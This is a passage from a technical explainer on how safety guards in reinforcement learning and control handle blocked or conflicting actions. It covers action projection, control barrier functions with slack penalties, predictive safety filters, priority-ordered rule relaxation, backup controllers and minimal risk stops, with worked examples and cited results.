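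A network trained with a mask is a particularly poor guide to which forbidden action is least bad. Huang and Ontañón show that masking sets the training signal for a blocked action's score to zero, so the network does not learn from that state to avoid the action. They used a mask that allowed only valid units to be selected while training agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. With the mask, the agents earned an average reward of 40 on every map size. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the average fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to select an invalid unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps.

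### The closest permitted action

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the guard can choose the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal. Krasowski and colleagues call this action projection. If the policy proposes $a$, the guard solves

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe}.$$

This requires a meaningful distance between actions. A turn of 20° is closer to straight ahead than a turn of 90°, but for a job scheduler, there is no obvious way to decide whether "pass" is closer to "start job 2" or "start job 3".

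Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this rule on their navigation robot. They compared a guard that returned any permitted action with one that kept the turning speed as close as possible to the policy's choice. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the target, averaged over five sets of 100 runs:

| Policy | No guard | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Same rules, closest action |
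|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 | 87 | 90 | 92 |
| Expert B | 88 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| Moderate A | 77 | 76 | 79 | 80 |
| Moderate B | 85 | 85 | 87 | 87 |
| Expert A without distance readings | 22 | 40 | 47 | 69 |

Choosing the closest action added 22 percentage points for the policy without distance readings. It added at most 2 for the others, which is within the variation between sets of runs. The guard probably corrects the policy without distance readings much more often, so the choice of substitute matters more. That policy still receives the target's location, so its proposals may point in a useful direction even when an obstacle is in the way.

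The closest safe action often lies at the edge of what the guard permits. If the robot must turn at least 20° to miss an obstacle, the rule selects a turn of exactly 20°, which leaves no margin for error in the model. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a guard that intervenes only when the policy is about to do something unsafe can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck.

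Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of guard on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor drone. One replaced unsafe actions with safe ones, another projected them to the closest safe action, and the third let the policy choose only from safe actions. All three kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, although it was comparatively simple to build.

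This result does not contradict that of Kim and colleagues, who added their guard to already trained policies. In the benchmark, the policies learned with the guard in place. Staying close to a policy's proposals may help less early in training, when they contain little useful information. The benchmark result also does not support random choice specifically, because the replacement category includes failsafe controllers as well as uniform draws.

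### Predicting the reward of each safe action

Q-values can mislead a guarded system if the policy learned them without the guard or before the environment changed. A turn may have a high Q-value because it leads to a short route that the guard will block two steps later. Jin and colleagues address this by recalculating the Q-values in a simulation that includes the guard.

Their guard first checks whether the policy's planned actions are safe for the next $N$ steps. If they are, it does not intervene. If they are not, it proceeds as follows:

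1. It copies the Q-values of all states that the system could reach within $N+1$ steps.
2. It simulates many single moves from nearby states, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one, and updates the copied Q-values with the results.
3. It usually takes the action with the highest updated value, but occasionally picks one at random. A final check replaces the action if it is unsafe.
4. After the move, it starts again from the new state.

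Jin and colleagues tested this on small grids where an agent had to reach a goal. They trained the policy on one version of each grid and tested it on another. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. For comparison, they used a guard that replaced every unsafe move with "stop". The table shows the number of steps the agent took, divided by the smallest number possible, averaged over several starting positions:

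| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Guard that stops | never arrived | 1.000 |
| Prediction, $N=0$ | never arrived | 1.073 |
| Prediction, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Prediction, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Policy retrained on the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |

When the obstacles were permanent, the agent reached the goal only with prediction. At the gate, stopping worked slightly better because the gate soon opened. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, the agent should take the longer way round, which was possible with their guard but not with the stopping guard.

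Looking further ahead takes more computing time. With new obstacles, each step took 1.15 seconds for $N=1$ and 1.76 seconds for $N=2$. The method also needs a model of the environment. Jin and colleagues guarantee the best route only if the obstacles do not move and the simulation covers every state the agent could reach.

Jin and colleagues describe random sampling of safe actions as common, but they compared their method only with stopping, so the experiment does not show whether prediction is better than random sampling. An agent that chose safe moves at random would probably have reached the goal eventually, though by a much longer route.

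### Breaking cycles with randomness

A controller that always makes the same choice in the same state can repeat a cycle forever. For example, a robot may turn left to avoid one wall, meet a second wall, turn right, and meet the first wall again. Choosing randomly among the permitted actions can break the cycle. Suppose there are finitely many states, and a route of permitted actions leads to the goal from every state the robot can reach. If the robot gives every permitted action a positive probability, it will eventually reach the goal with probability 1, provided no accident ends the run first.

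Random moves can take a very long time to get a robot out of a cycle. Suppose a robot chooses at random on 10 per cent of its steps, and one of its four permitted moves leads out. It has a 2.5 per cent chance of escaping at each step and needs 40 steps on average. If it must make three such moves in a row because its usual choice would take it back each time, it needs more than 60,000 steps on average. In the test with new obstacles, Jin and colleagues' agent with $N=0$ was still in a loop after 30 steps. They concluded that it would need far more random exploration to reach the goal, whereas looking one step further ahead solved the problem.

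A rule against repetition can break cycles without random choices, but it can also cause a deadlock itself. Kim and colleagues' loop rule raised the success rate by 2 to 7 percentage points over the collision rules alone.

The safety cost of randomness depends on which actions the guard has let through. If the guard tolerates no risk and has a correct model, a random draw can waste time but cannot cause an accident. After the guard has loosened a risk threshold, the permitted actions may differ greatly in risk. If a controller selects action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, its choice adds an average risk of

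$$\sum_a q(a)\,\big(r(a) - r_{\min}\big)$$

above the safest action. Suppose the guard permits actions with risks of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.60. A uniform draw has an average risk of 0.41, which is 0.11 more than necessary, and one time in three it selects the action with a risk of 0.60. Following the policy's probabilities could be even worse if the policy prefers the most dangerous action.

A narrow band around the safest action, like that of Brorholt and colleagues, limits this added risk. In the example, a band of 0.05 leaves only the first two actions, and a uniform draw between them has an average risk of 0.315. A designer who wants randomness to break cycles can restrict the draw to such a band and use it only after the controller has detected a repeated state. The robot will still stay in the cycle if the actions that lead out of it are outside the band.

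## Relaxed safety constraints in continuous control

When an action is a number, such as a steering angle or a motor speed, a guard can represent the safe actions with inequalities and use a solver to find the one closest to the policy's proposal. Designers often let the solver violate an inequality, with a penalty, if no available action satisfies them all.

### Control barrier functions

Many guards derive their inequalities from a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive in the states the designer counts as safe and negative elsewhere. The rate at which $h$ changes, $\dot h(x,u)$, depends on the state $x$ and the command $u$. The guard permits a command if

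$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number called the gain. The condition allows $h$ to fall, but more slowly as it gets closer to zero.

Suppose a robot must not cross a line in front of a wall. Let $h$ be its distance from the line in metres and $u$ its velocity, which is positive when it moves away from the wall. Then $\dot h = u$, and with a gain of 1 per second the condition is $u \ge -h$. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when 2 metres from the line, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when half a metre away. At the line it may not move any closer to the wall. If a push carries it half a metre past the line, then $h = -0.5$ and the condition requires it to move back at 0.5 metres per second or more.

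Ames and colleagues explain that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it if its controller always meets the condition and its commands do not jump abruptly. To change the policy's command $k(x)$ as little as possible, the guard solves

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\,\lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

This is a quadratic program, because it minimizes a squared distance under constraints that are linear in $u$. If the policy proposes approaching the wall at 3 metres per second from 2 metres away, the guard reduces the speed to 2 metres per second. It would leave a proposed speed of 1 metre per second unchanged.

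By definition, $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state the designer considers has at least one available command that meets the condition. A guard with one valid barrier function therefore cannot deadlock in those states. Deadlocks occur when a designer uses a function that does not meet this definition or combines several functions whose conditions conflict.

### When no command meets the conditions

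Distance alone is often not a valid barrier function. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a robot that controls its acceleration and is moving towards a wall. At speed $v$ and with a maximum braking rate of $\bar u$, the robot needs a distance of $v^2/(2\bar u)$ to stop. At 4 metres per second and a braking limit of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. If the robot is 3 metres away, it has not yet collided, but it will hit the wall at 2 metres per second even under full braking.

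A guard that used the distance as $h$ would also have no solution in this state. The distance is shrinking at 4 metres per second, but the condition with a gain of 1 allows at most 3, and changing the acceleration does not change the speed at that instant. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) lists this among the causes of infeasibility, the control theory term for a program having no solution. The other causes are limits on the command and a conflict between a safety condition and a condition that moves the system towards its goal.

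Ames and colleagues describe how to build a barrier function that respects actuator limits. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h(x)$ as the smallest safety margin the system would have during that manoeuvre if it started from state $x$. Under mild conditions, the manoeuvre meets the barrier condition in every state where $h$ is zero or positive, so the program has a solution there. For the braking robot, $h$ is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 3 metres, $h$ equals $-1$, which correctly marks the state as unsafe.

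Several conditions can still conflict. If the command is a single number, each condition sets either a lower or an upper bound on it, and the actuator's limits add one of each. The program has a solution exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give an example with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and an acceleration $u$ between $-2$ and $2$. One of its five safety functions is $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 1$. At position 2 and velocity $-2.8$, $h_1$ is 0.2, so the state counts as safe. But $\dot h_1 = x_2 + u = u - 2.8$, and with a gain of 1 the guard requires

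$$u - 2.8 \ge -0.2, \quad \text{or} \quad u \ge 2.6,$$

which is more than the actuator can deliver.

### Testing for a solution in advance

Mousavi and colleagues show how to find such states before deployment. They consider linear systems with linear safety functions, in which many conditions act on the command in the same direction. For these systems, they derive a finite list of inequalities that describes exactly where the program has a solution. A linear program can then check whether this region covers every state in which the guard must work, and can also choose gains that make the region cover those states.

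A larger gain loosens a condition where the safety margin is positive but has no effect where the margin is zero. The designer can therefore remove some conflicts by tuning the gains, but others require a redesign. In the example, another safety function keeps the position above $-1$, and the original guard allowed an approach speed of up to $x_1 + 1$, or 3 at position 2. Mousavi and colleagues halved this limit, to 1.5 at position 2, which excludes the state with velocity $-2.8$. They also used the same final gain for all five functions. After the limit is halved, the program has a solution in every remaining state if this gain is at least 7/19, or about 0.37, and they set it to 0.4.

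They also tested a guard designed by this method in a nonlinear simulation of an aircraft, with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. It kept all three within their limits, with a peak load of 0.0077 g against a limit of 0.008 g. A guard that enforced only the first two limits let the load reach 0.0098 g. The proof covers the linear model used for the design, so the simulation is separate evidence that the guard works on a more realistic model of the aircraft.

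Some systems need no such test. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) considers robots whose command sets their velocity directly. A command of zero meets every condition as long as all the barrier functions are zero or positive, because standing still changes none of them. Zero plays the same role as "pass" in the job scheduler. The paper contrasts this with pursuing an evading target, whose own movement changes the barrier function, so a robot that stands still may violate the condition.

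### Putting a price on violations

If the program may have no solution, the designer can add a slack variable $\delta \ge 0$, which measures how far the command falls short of the condition:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 + \text{price}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x) - \delta.$$

With enough slack, every command meets the relaxed condition, so the program always has a solution. The penalty on slack discourages using more of it than necessary.

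The designer also chooses which conditions receive slack. Ames and colleagues use an optimization program with a safety condition and a goal condition that requires the system to approach a target at a certain rate. They add slack only to the goal condition, so when the two conflict, the system gives up progress toward the target rather than safety. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) relaxes learned safety constraints but not the input limits, so the solver never returns a command that the motors cannot carry out.

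The form of the price matters, as a case with one command shows. Suppose the policy wants $u = 1$ and safety requires $u \le 0$. With slack, the constraint becomes $u \le \delta$. Under a quadratic price of weight $w$, the solver sets $\delta = u$ and minimizes

$$(u-1)^2 + w u^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u = \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

The result is always above zero, so the guard violates the constraint even though $u = 0$ is available and safe. With a linear penalty, the guard minimizes $(u-1)^2 + wu$ over $u \ge 0$, which gives $u = 1 - w/2$ when $w < 2$ and $u = 0$ when $w \ge 2$. If the actuator cannot go below 1, the violation is 1 under either penalty.

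| Weight $w$ | Violation, quadratic price | Violation, linear price | Violation if the actuator cannot go below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The two penalties differ because the quadratic penalty is almost zero for a very small violation. At $u = 0$, moving slightly towards the policy's command reduces the first term at a rate of 2, while the quadratic penalty rises at a rate of zero. A linear penalty rises at the rate $w$ from the start, so a weight of 2 is enough to cancel the benefit. The required weight depends on the policy's command. If the command were $u = 5$, the linear penalty would need a weight of 10.

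In *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Yaghoubi, Fainekos and colleagues (2021) applied a linear penalty to slack in a guard that limits the risk of a collision over a short horizon. Their example of an unavoidable violation is another driver steering into the car's lane or braking hard. In a simulated lane change among 15 other vehicles, the guard was set to keep the risk below 0.1. At two instants no command could meet that limit, so the guard used slack, and its calculated upper bound on the risk rose above 0.1. They state that where the original program has a solution, the relaxed program matches it as the penalty grows without limit. The one-dimensional case shows that a finite linear penalty can be enough for the two to match.

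### What happens to the guarantee

The proof that the system stays in the safe set applies only while the slack on the safety condition is zero. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that programs with slack on both the safety and goal conditions always have a solution, but that the solution may be neither safe nor stabilizing.

A weaker guarantee remains if the designer can prove that the slack never exceeds some number $\bar\delta$. When $h$ has fallen to $-\bar\delta/\alpha$, the relaxed condition gives

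$$\dot h \ge \alpha\cdot\frac{\bar\delta}{\alpha} - \bar\delta = 0,$$

so $h$ cannot fall any further. For the robot near the wall, a gain of 1 and a maximum slack of 0.1 metres per second mean that it goes at most 0.1 metres past the line. The designer could then draw the line 0.1 metres further from the wall. Without a proven bound on the slack, the required margin is unknown.

Frequent use of slack may indicate that the barrier function itself is wrong. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) draws this conclusion about a guard that it tested as a comparison method. The task was to steer a generative model towards samples that satisfy given constraints, not to control a robot. Without slack, the guard's optimization program had no solution at some point in every example, and the relaxed version sometimes violated the constraints or made the generation process diverge.

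Learned barrier functions may need less slack if their training takes actuator limits into account. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network as a barrier function from recorded data and used it in an optimisation program that penalised slack quadratically. They report that slack stayed close to zero throughout their experiments and attribute this to the training. In one task, a vehicle with a fixed speed and controllable steering had to avoid a round obstacle. A policy that imitated the recorded behaviour was safe in 48.9 per cent of episodes without a guard and in 98.3 per cent with the V-OCBF guard.

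With a quadratic penalty, the solver uses some slack whenever the safety condition forces it to change the policy's command, as in the one-dimensional case. The formal guarantee therefore lapses whenever the guard intervenes, even if the slack is close to zero. The guard also relied on a learned model of the vehicle. When Tayal and colleagues replaced this model with the true equations of motion, the share of safe episodes rose to 99.5 per cent, so slack may not be the main cause of the failures seen with the learned model. They describe their safety guarantees as empirical because they have not formally verified the learned barrier function.

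### Returning to the safe set

If a disturbance pushes a system out of the safe set, a valid barrier function brings it back, provided that some available command still meets the condition. When no command does, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) suggests adding slack so that the guard can still attempt to return the system to the safe set. Whether the system recovers depends on how the program handles slack over time.

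*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) studies this problem for a guard that plans ahead. At each step the guard, called a predictive safety filter, searches for a sequence of $N$ commands that keeps the system within its constraints and ends in a set of states known to be safe. It chooses a sequence whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's proposal, carries out that command, and then plans again. If the model is correct and a plan exists at one step, a plan also exists at the next, because the guard can follow the rest of the old plan and add one more command that keeps the system in the final set. An unexpected disturbance can leave the system in a state from which no such plan exists.

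A simple remedy uses slack in two stages. The guard first finds the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve. It then allows exactly that much violation and picks the command closest to the policy's. This always gives a command, and it changes nothing when a plan without violations exists. But Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that it is unclear whether the system will ever return to a state where such a plan exists. Suppose the best plan violates a constraint by 0.1 two steps from now. At the next step, the guard may find a different plan that also violates it by 0.1 two steps ahead. The total violation hasn't changed, so the guard could keep postponing it without ever finding a plan that has none.

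The predictive control barrier function removes this possibility with two changes. The first tightens the constraints more for states later in the plan. If the extra margins are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the current state and the next two, a violation of 0.1 two steps ahead counts as $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. If the guard follows the same plan, at the next decision the violation is one step away and counts as 0.2. A new plan that postpones the violation would still count as 0.3, so the guard no longer accepts it and the total slack has to fall.

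The second change deals with plans that do not reach the final safe set within $N$ steps. The designer supplies an ordinary barrier function $h_f$ for the area around that set, written so that lower values are safer. From any state in the area, some command reduces $h_f$, so extending the plan by one command brings its end closer to the set. The guard now minimizes

$$h_{\text{PB}}(x) = \min\Big(\alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\lVert \xi_i\rVert\Big),$$

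where $\xi_i$ is the slack at step $i$ of the plan, $\xi_N$ is the slack on reaching the final set, and $\alpha_f$ is a weight. This minimum is zero exactly when a plan without violations exists under the tightened constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that it is itself a barrier function, so the guard brings the system back towards the states where it is zero.

The proof has several conditions:

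- The system must follow the model during the recovery, so another large disturbance could interrupt it.
- The designer must find a suitable $h_f$, and the final safe set must satisfy the tightened constraints.
- The weight $\alpha_f$ must be large enough.
- The recovery must start in a state where $h_{\text{PB}}$ is below a certain limit. Further away, the program still has a solution, but the proof does not cover it.

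The theorem also gives no time limit for recovery. The system approaches the safe states over time and may violate constraints on the way. This is acceptable for a temperature that can briefly exceed its limit, but not for a drone that could hit a building before it recovers. Even in normal operation, the tightened constraints make the guard treat some states as unsafe when the original filter could still find a plan from them.

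### Relaxing rules in order of priority

When several rules conflict, the guard needs a method for selecting which to relax. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) describes a guard for unmanned boats that adds slack only to the constraints that leave the optimisation problem without a solution. The problem can become unsolvable when boats start too close together or when wind and currents push them towards one another. A high penalty on the slack makes the solver select strong manoeuvres that separate the boats quickly.

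If two rules conflict only with each other, relaxing either one restores a solution, so the designer has to decide which matters more. Given a priority order, the guard first minimizes violation of the most important rule, then keeps that violation fixed while minimizing violation of the next, and so on. Rulebooks for automated vehicles rank rules this way, although they can leave some pairs unranked.

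Suppose a car is about to pass a pedestrian at the right-hand edge of the road. Let $u$ be how far it moves to the left, in metres. Safe clearance requires $u \ge 1.5$, while the rule against crossing the centre line requires $u \le 1$. The policy proposes $u = 0.2$. If clearance ranks above the centre line, the guard proceeds as follows:

1. It minimizes the shortfall in clearance. Any $u$ of at least 1.5 reduces this to zero.
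2. Among those values, it minimizes the distance by which the car crosses the centre line. The best value is 1.5, which crosses it by 0.5 metres.
3. It would then choose the remaining value closest to the policy's proposal, but only 1.5 is left.

If a barrier stops the car from moving more than 1.2 metres, the first step leaves a shortfall of 0.3 metres. The second step cannot increase that shortfall, so the car moves 1.2 metres and crosses the line by 0.2 metres.

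Giving the more important rule a higher price does not always have the same effect. With quadratic prices of weight 10 for clearance and 1 for the centre line, and ignoring the policy's proposal, the best value is

$$u = \frac{10 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1}{11} \approx 1.45,$$

so the car passes about 5 centimetres too close to the pedestrian. Linear prices with the same weights give 1.5. But if eleven minor rules, each with a weight of 1, all required $u \le 1$, together they would outweigh the clearance rule and the car would move only 1 metre. In a strict priority order, lower-ranked rules cannot outweigh a higher one, however many there are.

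The two-stage program of Wabersich and Zeilinger has two priority levels. It first minimizes the safety violation, then takes the policy's command into account. Each further level requires another optimization at every step, which takes time that a fast-moving vehicle may not have.

A strict order can also give up a lot on a lower-ranked rule for a tiny gain on a higher-ranked one. The car would cross the centre line by any distance the road allows to gain the last centimetre of clearance, even with a lorry approaching. The designer can place a rule against head-on collisions above the clearance rule. A tolerance also helps. If the guard ignores clearance shortfalls of up to 5 centimetres, it can choose $u = 1.45$ and keep the car slightly further from the oncoming lane.

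## Stopping, backup controllers and asking a person

When a guard permits no action, it can also keep its rules and thresholds unchanged and use a fixed default. The table lists the usual defaults.

| Response | Trigger | Action | Way back to normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the program | the rules block every action | the controller sends no more commands | someone restarts the program |
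| Pass or sleep | no action is admissible, or another condition set by the designer holds | the system does nothing for one step | the guard checks again at the next step |
| Backup controller | the policy's action could lead to a state from which the backup controller cannot recover | the backup controller chooses the action | the policy proposes an action that passes the check |
| Hand over to a person | a deadlock, low confidence, or conditions the system was not built for | a person decides what to do | the person returns control |

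### Ending the program

In the scenario-based guards that Ashrov and Katz describe, the program terminates if the rules block every action the network could select. This keeps the controller from choosing a forbidden action, but it does not determine what the machine does next. A job scheduler starts no more jobs. A robot's motors may stop when commands cease, or may continue with the last command. If that command was to drive forward at 0.2 metres per second, the robot travels 12 metres in the next minute. Engineers can prevent this with a timer in the motor controller that stops the wheels if no command arrives within a set time.

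Restarting the program helps only if something has changed. In Katz's example of the conflicting correction and variety rules, a restart clears the count of repeated outputs, so the system can perform $y_2$ three more times before it deadlocks again. The three-move robot's deadlock depends only on its current input, so if the obstacle is still there, the robot deadlocks again as soon as it restarts.

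### Passing and sleeping

A pass keeps the program running and lets the guard check again at the next step. It resolves a deadlock only if the situation changes while the system waits, as often happens in a scheduler when running jobs finish and free up processors. In other settings, waiting lets the situation get worse.

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) uses a sleep action in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated attack on a company network. Five software agents defend the network for 500 steps while a scripted attacker tries to spread through it. An agent can restore an infected machine from a clean copy, which removes the attacker but takes the machine offline. Silva therefore limits the agents to 50 restores in total per episode. Other budgets allow 20 firewall changes and 10 restores without visible evidence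 of an attack.

Three conditions can make the system replace an agent's action with Sleep, which does nothing for one step:

- The policy gives every action a probability below a confidence threshold.
- The proposed action would draw on a budget that the agents have already used up.
- The system's predictions of network risk after different actions vary too much, with a standard deviation above 0.7.

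A separate screen ranks the types of action by predicted risk and cost, and uses Sleep if it finds no safe action.

With the default settings, only the budget condition is likely to have had much effect. The default confidence threshold is 0, and no probability can be below 0. The third condition can almost never hold, because the standard deviation of the predicted risks, which lie between 0 and 1, cannot exceed 0.5, or about 0.71 if the program compares only two actions and uses the usual small-sample correction.

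An agent that sleeps because of low confidence can act again as soon as its confidence recovers, but a used-up budget does not reset until the next episode. A restore takes five steps, so five agents could use all 50 restores in the first 50 steps. They could not restore any machine in the remaining 450 steps, but they could still take actions that have no budget, such as analysing a machine.

Silva compared these policies with agents that ignored the budgets and with agents that always slept. Scores closer to zero are better:

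| Policy | Average score | Episodes over the restore budget | Average restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sleep | −6,792 | 0% | 0 |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 100% | 426.1 |
| Trained without budgets (MAPPO-GAT) | −3,979 | 100% | 355.4 |
| Trained with budgets (C-MAPPO-GAT) | −6,992 | 0.3% | 15.5 |
| Trained with budgets and the risk screen (ACD³-GAT) | −8,144 | 13.8% | 48.2 |

Agents that always slept scored higher than both budgeted policies and never exceeded a budget. Their lead over C-MAPPO-GAT is small and may be due to chance, since the sleeping agents' score comes from 140 episodes and C-MAPPO-GAT's from 600. Even so, these results are no evidence that the budgeted policies protected the network better than doing nothing. The agents without budgets show that acting can help a great deal, but they used about seven times the permitted number of restores.

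The policy with the risk screen averaged 48.2 restores, so it probably used nearly its whole budget in most episodes. The policy could exceed its budget because the screen blocks restores only after the budget reaches zero. If one restore is left and all five agents request one in the same step, all five requests may pass the check. A guard that shares a budget among agents can avoid this by reserving each restore before it approves the next.

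### Backup controllers that halt

A backup controller is a second controller, usually much simpler than the policy, that engineers design to keep the system safe. In model predictive shielding, the guard simulates what would happen if the system carried out the policy's action and the backup controller then took over. If the backup controller can bring the system to a safe resting state within a set number of steps, the guard permits the action. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

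Suppose the braking robot from the section on continuous control drives towards a wall at 4 metres per second and so needs 4 metres to stop. The guard checks every 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.8 metres. At 5 metres from the wall, the guard lets the robot keep its speed, because it will still have 4.2 metres left at the next check. At 4.2 metres, keeping the same speed would leave only 3.4 metres, so the backup controller brakes and the robot stops 0.2 metres from the wall. If the model is correct and the robot starts in a state from which it can recover, the backup controller can always stop it safely, because the guard permitted the previous action only after checking that the robot could still stop afterwards.

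Halting keeps the robot safe but does not help it get around the wall. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this cost as recovery regret:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,I(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_{\text{backup}}(s))\big)\big].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the backup controller acts in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the highest future reward the system could obtain from $s$, and $Q^*$ is the highest it could obtain after first taking the backup controller's action. The average gives more weight to states the system visits often.

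One method keeps the safety check but replaces the halting action. When the check rejects an action, a planner looks for a five-step route that stays within states from which the backup controller could still recover. It chooses among routes by adding the reward along each one to the policy's estimate of the reward after that. The system halts only if the planner finds no route.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated navigation tasks. In the tasks with gates, rotating circular walls with small openings surround the goal. These are the results for an agent that controls its acceleration in every direction:

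| Task | Interventions per episode, halting | Interventions per episode, planning | Final reward, halting | Final reward, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One gate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two gates with thicker walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

Halting worked well when the guard rarely had to intervene. In the hardest task, the guard kept the agent safe, but its backup controller pushed the agent back whenever it tried to enter the first gate, and by the end of training most runs never got past that gate. In many tasks, interventions became more frequent as training continued. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so obstacles blocked it more often.

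Across the eight tasks with moving objects, the paper's results table gives an average of 90.4 interventions per episode with halting and 21.3 with planning, a reduction of 76 per cent. The paper's text instead gives averages of 124.1 and 24.7. The planner chose better recovery actions and the policy also learned from them during training, and either or both could have caused the reduction. The comparison therefore does not show how much the planner would help a policy already trained with a halting backup.

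Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the guard intervened. The robot in the wall example would travel 1.6 metres in that time, so its guard would have to start planning earlier or brake while it planned. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce the delay. Their method also assumes a perfect model without random events.

### Backup controllers with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a guard that learns from experience how the system moves, so it does not require a known model. The guard also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Engineers supply a backup controller and an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge.

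Each time the policy proposes an action, the guard predicts the range of possible states at every step of a recovery. It permits the action if every range contains only safe states and the last range lies within the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller steers the system towards the invariant set until an action proposed by the policy passes the check.

The guard allows a small probability of error at each step, and these probabilities add up over a run. In the experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the limit was 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, or 0.1 in total. The robot is therefore guaranteed to stay safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 0.90, provided that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct.

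At the end of training, the guarded systems were safe in every test run in all ten environments, although some had violated safety rules earlier, while the model was still inaccurate. In Hopper, the robot stayed upright for the whole episode and earned the full survival reward of 1,000, but the backup controller intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends heavily on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the invariant set. Engineers also need to record how often the backup controller acts, because a safety record alone would not show whether the learned policy was ever in control.

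The guard also limited performance in a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed. With the guard, the average reward was 30.7 and there were no safety violations. A method that only penalized violations during training earned 152.0, but stayed safe with probability 0.98.

### When stopping is safe

A default is fail-safe only if the system can reach a safe state and stay there. The system stays safe once it enters an invariant set made up entirely of safe states, so the guard must start the default early enough to reach that set.

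Shperberg and colleagues' formula for a guarded policy does not specify the default, but they give an example in which any default would come too late. From state $s_1$, both available actions lead to $s_2$, then to $s_3$, and eventually to an unsafe state $s_n$. The mistake was the action that led to $s_1$. Model predictive shielding avoids this problem by checking for a way to recover before it permits an action.

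A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, because it can stand still on a level floor for hours. Its designer still has to consider where it stops, since it could block an emergency exit. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. It can circle, but only until it runs out of fuel, so its default action has to end in a landing. The same applies to a hovering drone with ten minutes of battery left.

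A car can stop and stay still, but other traffic may make the place where it stops unsafe. Suppose a car halts in a motorway lane just after a bend, and another car approaches at 30 metres per second. If the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 45 metres for the reaction and 75 metres for braking, or 120 metres in total. If the driver can see the stopped car only from 100 metres away, the second car hits it at

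$$\sqrt{30^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 55} \approx 15.5 \text{ metres per second}.$$

A guard that checked only whether its own car might drive into something would classify this stop as safe.

Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot finish a trip. The British standards body BSI defines it in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The vehicle reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Reasons for the manoeuvre include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, conditions outside those the system was designed for, and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

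The definition requires the manoeuvre to reduce risk, not to eliminate it. BSI adds that the form of the minimal risk condition depends heavily on the conditions the system was designed for. A slow shuttle on a private site might stop where it is, while a motorway vehicle might need to reach the hard shoulder.

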